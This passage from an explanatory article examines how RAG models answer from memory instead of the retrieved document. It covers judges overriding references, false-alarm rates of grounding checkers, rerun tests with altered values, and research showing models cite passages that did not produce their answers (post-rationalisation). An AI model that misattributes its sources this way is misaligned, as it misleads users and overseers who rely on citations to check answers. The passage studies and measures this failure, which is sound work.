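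Instructing GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference only partly solved the problem. Random false references lowered its accuracy on the science questions by 34.1 points with that instruction, compared with 48.7 points with the standard prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the loss to 66.2 points. In one case, the reference gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge rejected the reference in its reasoning, gave Shere Khan as the correct answer, and therefore marked the candidate answer that matched the reference as incorrect.

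Checking prompts can be ambiguous about whether the model may use its own knowledge. One prompt in *ThinknCheck* (2026) tells the model to decide "only using the facts in the document", but also that it has "access to a wealth of information".

Sun and colleagues found a similar bias in a small test comparing GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 examples. They suggest that stronger models may make the bias worse, but part of their evidence is a different failure, in which GPT-5.2 followed documents too much when the task called for memory. GPT-5's results in the table suggest that stronger models may lessen the bias, though Lee and colleagues used short reference answers, not long documents.

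A judge model from another company won't necessarily help, since every large model has learned the speed of light. Instead of asking for a verdict, it may be safer to have a model copy the value from the retrieved page without seeing the reply, and then have an ordinary program compare that value with the one in the reply.

### How many flags are right?

Even a good checker raises mostly false alarms when memory answers are rare. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 replies are memory answers that contradict the document, and that the checker catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

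- memory answers caught: 0.80 × 30 = 24
- good replies flagged: 0.05 × 970 ≈ 48

Only about 24 of the 72 flags, or one in three, are right. The check is still useful, because a person can review 72 replies more easily than 1,000, and only 6 answers from memory remain among the other 928. But automatically correcting every flagged reply would change twice as many good replies as bad ones.

Real checkers may do worse. A checker with GauntletScore's average rates on LLM-AggreFact would raise about 23 correct flags and 176 false alarms on the same 1,000 replies, so only 12% of its flags would be right. If 300 of the 1,000 replies were memory answers, the original checker would raise 240 correct flags and 35 false alarms, and 87% of its flags would be right. A check is therefore most useful on documents known to contain unusual values.

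Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, give a rule for when flags are worth having. If missing a memory answer is c times as bad as flagging a good reply, flags help only when the share that are right is greater than

1 / (1 + c)

If a third of the flags are right, acting on them is worthwhile only when missing a memory answer is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. If 12% are right, a miss has to be more than about seven times as bad. That is easy to accept when the question is about a drug dose, but less so when it is a homework question.

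### Two tests for the source of an answer

A grounding check tests only whether the document supports an answer, so it won't catch an answer taken from memory that agrees with the document. Two other tests give evidence about where an answer came from.

A closed-book comparison takes only one short call to the model. It can confirm that a wrong answer matches the model's memory, but when memory and the document agree, it can't show which one the answer came from.

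The other test is to change the document and ask again, which applies the paired-document method to a single answer. If the student changes 2.3 × 10^8 to 2.4 × 10^8 and the model still replies 299,792,458, the reply doesn't depend on the printed number. The test works even when the original document agrees with the model's memory.

A rerun takes much more compute, because the model has to process the whole document again for each value. Testing 20 values separately in a 200,000-token document would mean processing about 4 million tokens.

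Abbas and colleagues used reruns to measure how often six small open models answered from memory. They gave the models 800 questions with five short passages each, then changed a number in the passages that also appeared in the model's answer and asked again. Among the replies that clearly gave either the original or the changed number, the share that gave the original ranged from 1.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

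Their results also show that a rerun can easily mislead. They first forgot to change the numbers in the passages' titles, which raised the apparent rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 8.2% to 18.7%. Small changes also give a fairer test than large ones. Moving dates by 2 to 5 years gave a rate of 4.6% for the same model, while moving them by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%, presumably because the distant dates were less plausible.

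The closed-book comparison was weak evidence by itself that an answer came from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value without the passages for 220 of the claims, but on the rerun it followed the changed passages for 191 of them and answered from memory for only 29 (13%). It also answered from memory for 6 of the 205 claims it couldn't answer closed-book.

Developers with access to logits can instead compare the probability of the value with and without the passages, which doesn't require generating a new reply. This comparison was the best of the ten methods Abbas and colleagues tested, but at most 45% of its flags were right. They conclude that it measures what a model knows rather than what it used to answer.

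### What a citation proves

A citation makes an answer easier to check. If the reply gives 299,792,458 and cites page 112, the student can open that page, find 2.3 × 10^8 and reject the answer. If the number on the page matches the reply, the handout supports the answer, but the model may still have got it from memory.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also helped produce that statement. A model may answer from memory and then cite a passage that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for sources afterwards. Their citations can show that a source supports the answer, but not that the answer came from it.

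To look for post-rationalisation, the researchers took a few words from a statement in an answer by Command R+, a model built for answering from retrieved passages, added them to another passage and asked the question again. When the statement reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from a random document, 57% if it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

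Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. In the control, the model still cited the passages it had already cited, so counting those citations is misleading. Adding four words to a passage the model hadn't cited moved 14% of citations on Natural Questions, but only 3% on a set of questions about web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead.

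Developers had trained three versions of the model to search for correct answers, but these did no better. Rewarding a correct answer doesn't teach a model to cite the passage it used.

These experiments show that models choose citations partly by matching words, but they don't show that the answers came from memory. The model may have read Ledger's name in the right article and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the planted words are in the doctored passage, so citing it could count as following the instructions. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the citation process inside one model with 8 billion weights. As Abbas and colleagues summarise it, the study found that this process relies on shallow cues and runs alongside the process that produces the answer.

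The reruns by Abbas and colleagues give more direct evidence because they identify answers that kept a value no longer in the passages. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these memory answers had a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages, so a citation did not indicate that the model had used the text.

Trained entailment models didn't expose these citations. One such model checked each Qwen2.5-7B answer against the passage it cited, but it separated memory answers from the others barely better than chance (AUC 0.53) and gave the memory answers a higher support score on average. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, but this can't be the whole explanation because they had removed the original value from every passage. The entailment model evidently failed to detect a changed number in the text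 it was checking.

Searching the cited passage for the number in the answer would have worked better. The number was missing from all 35 passages cited for memory answers but present in 96.5% of those cited for the other 373 answers. The search would have flagged all 35 memory answers and about 13 others, so nearly three quarters of its flags would have been right. The experiment makes this easy because the researchers used the same kind of search to remove the numbers. But the student's case is just as easy if the reply cites the page with the altered value, because 299,792,458 doesn't appear on that page.
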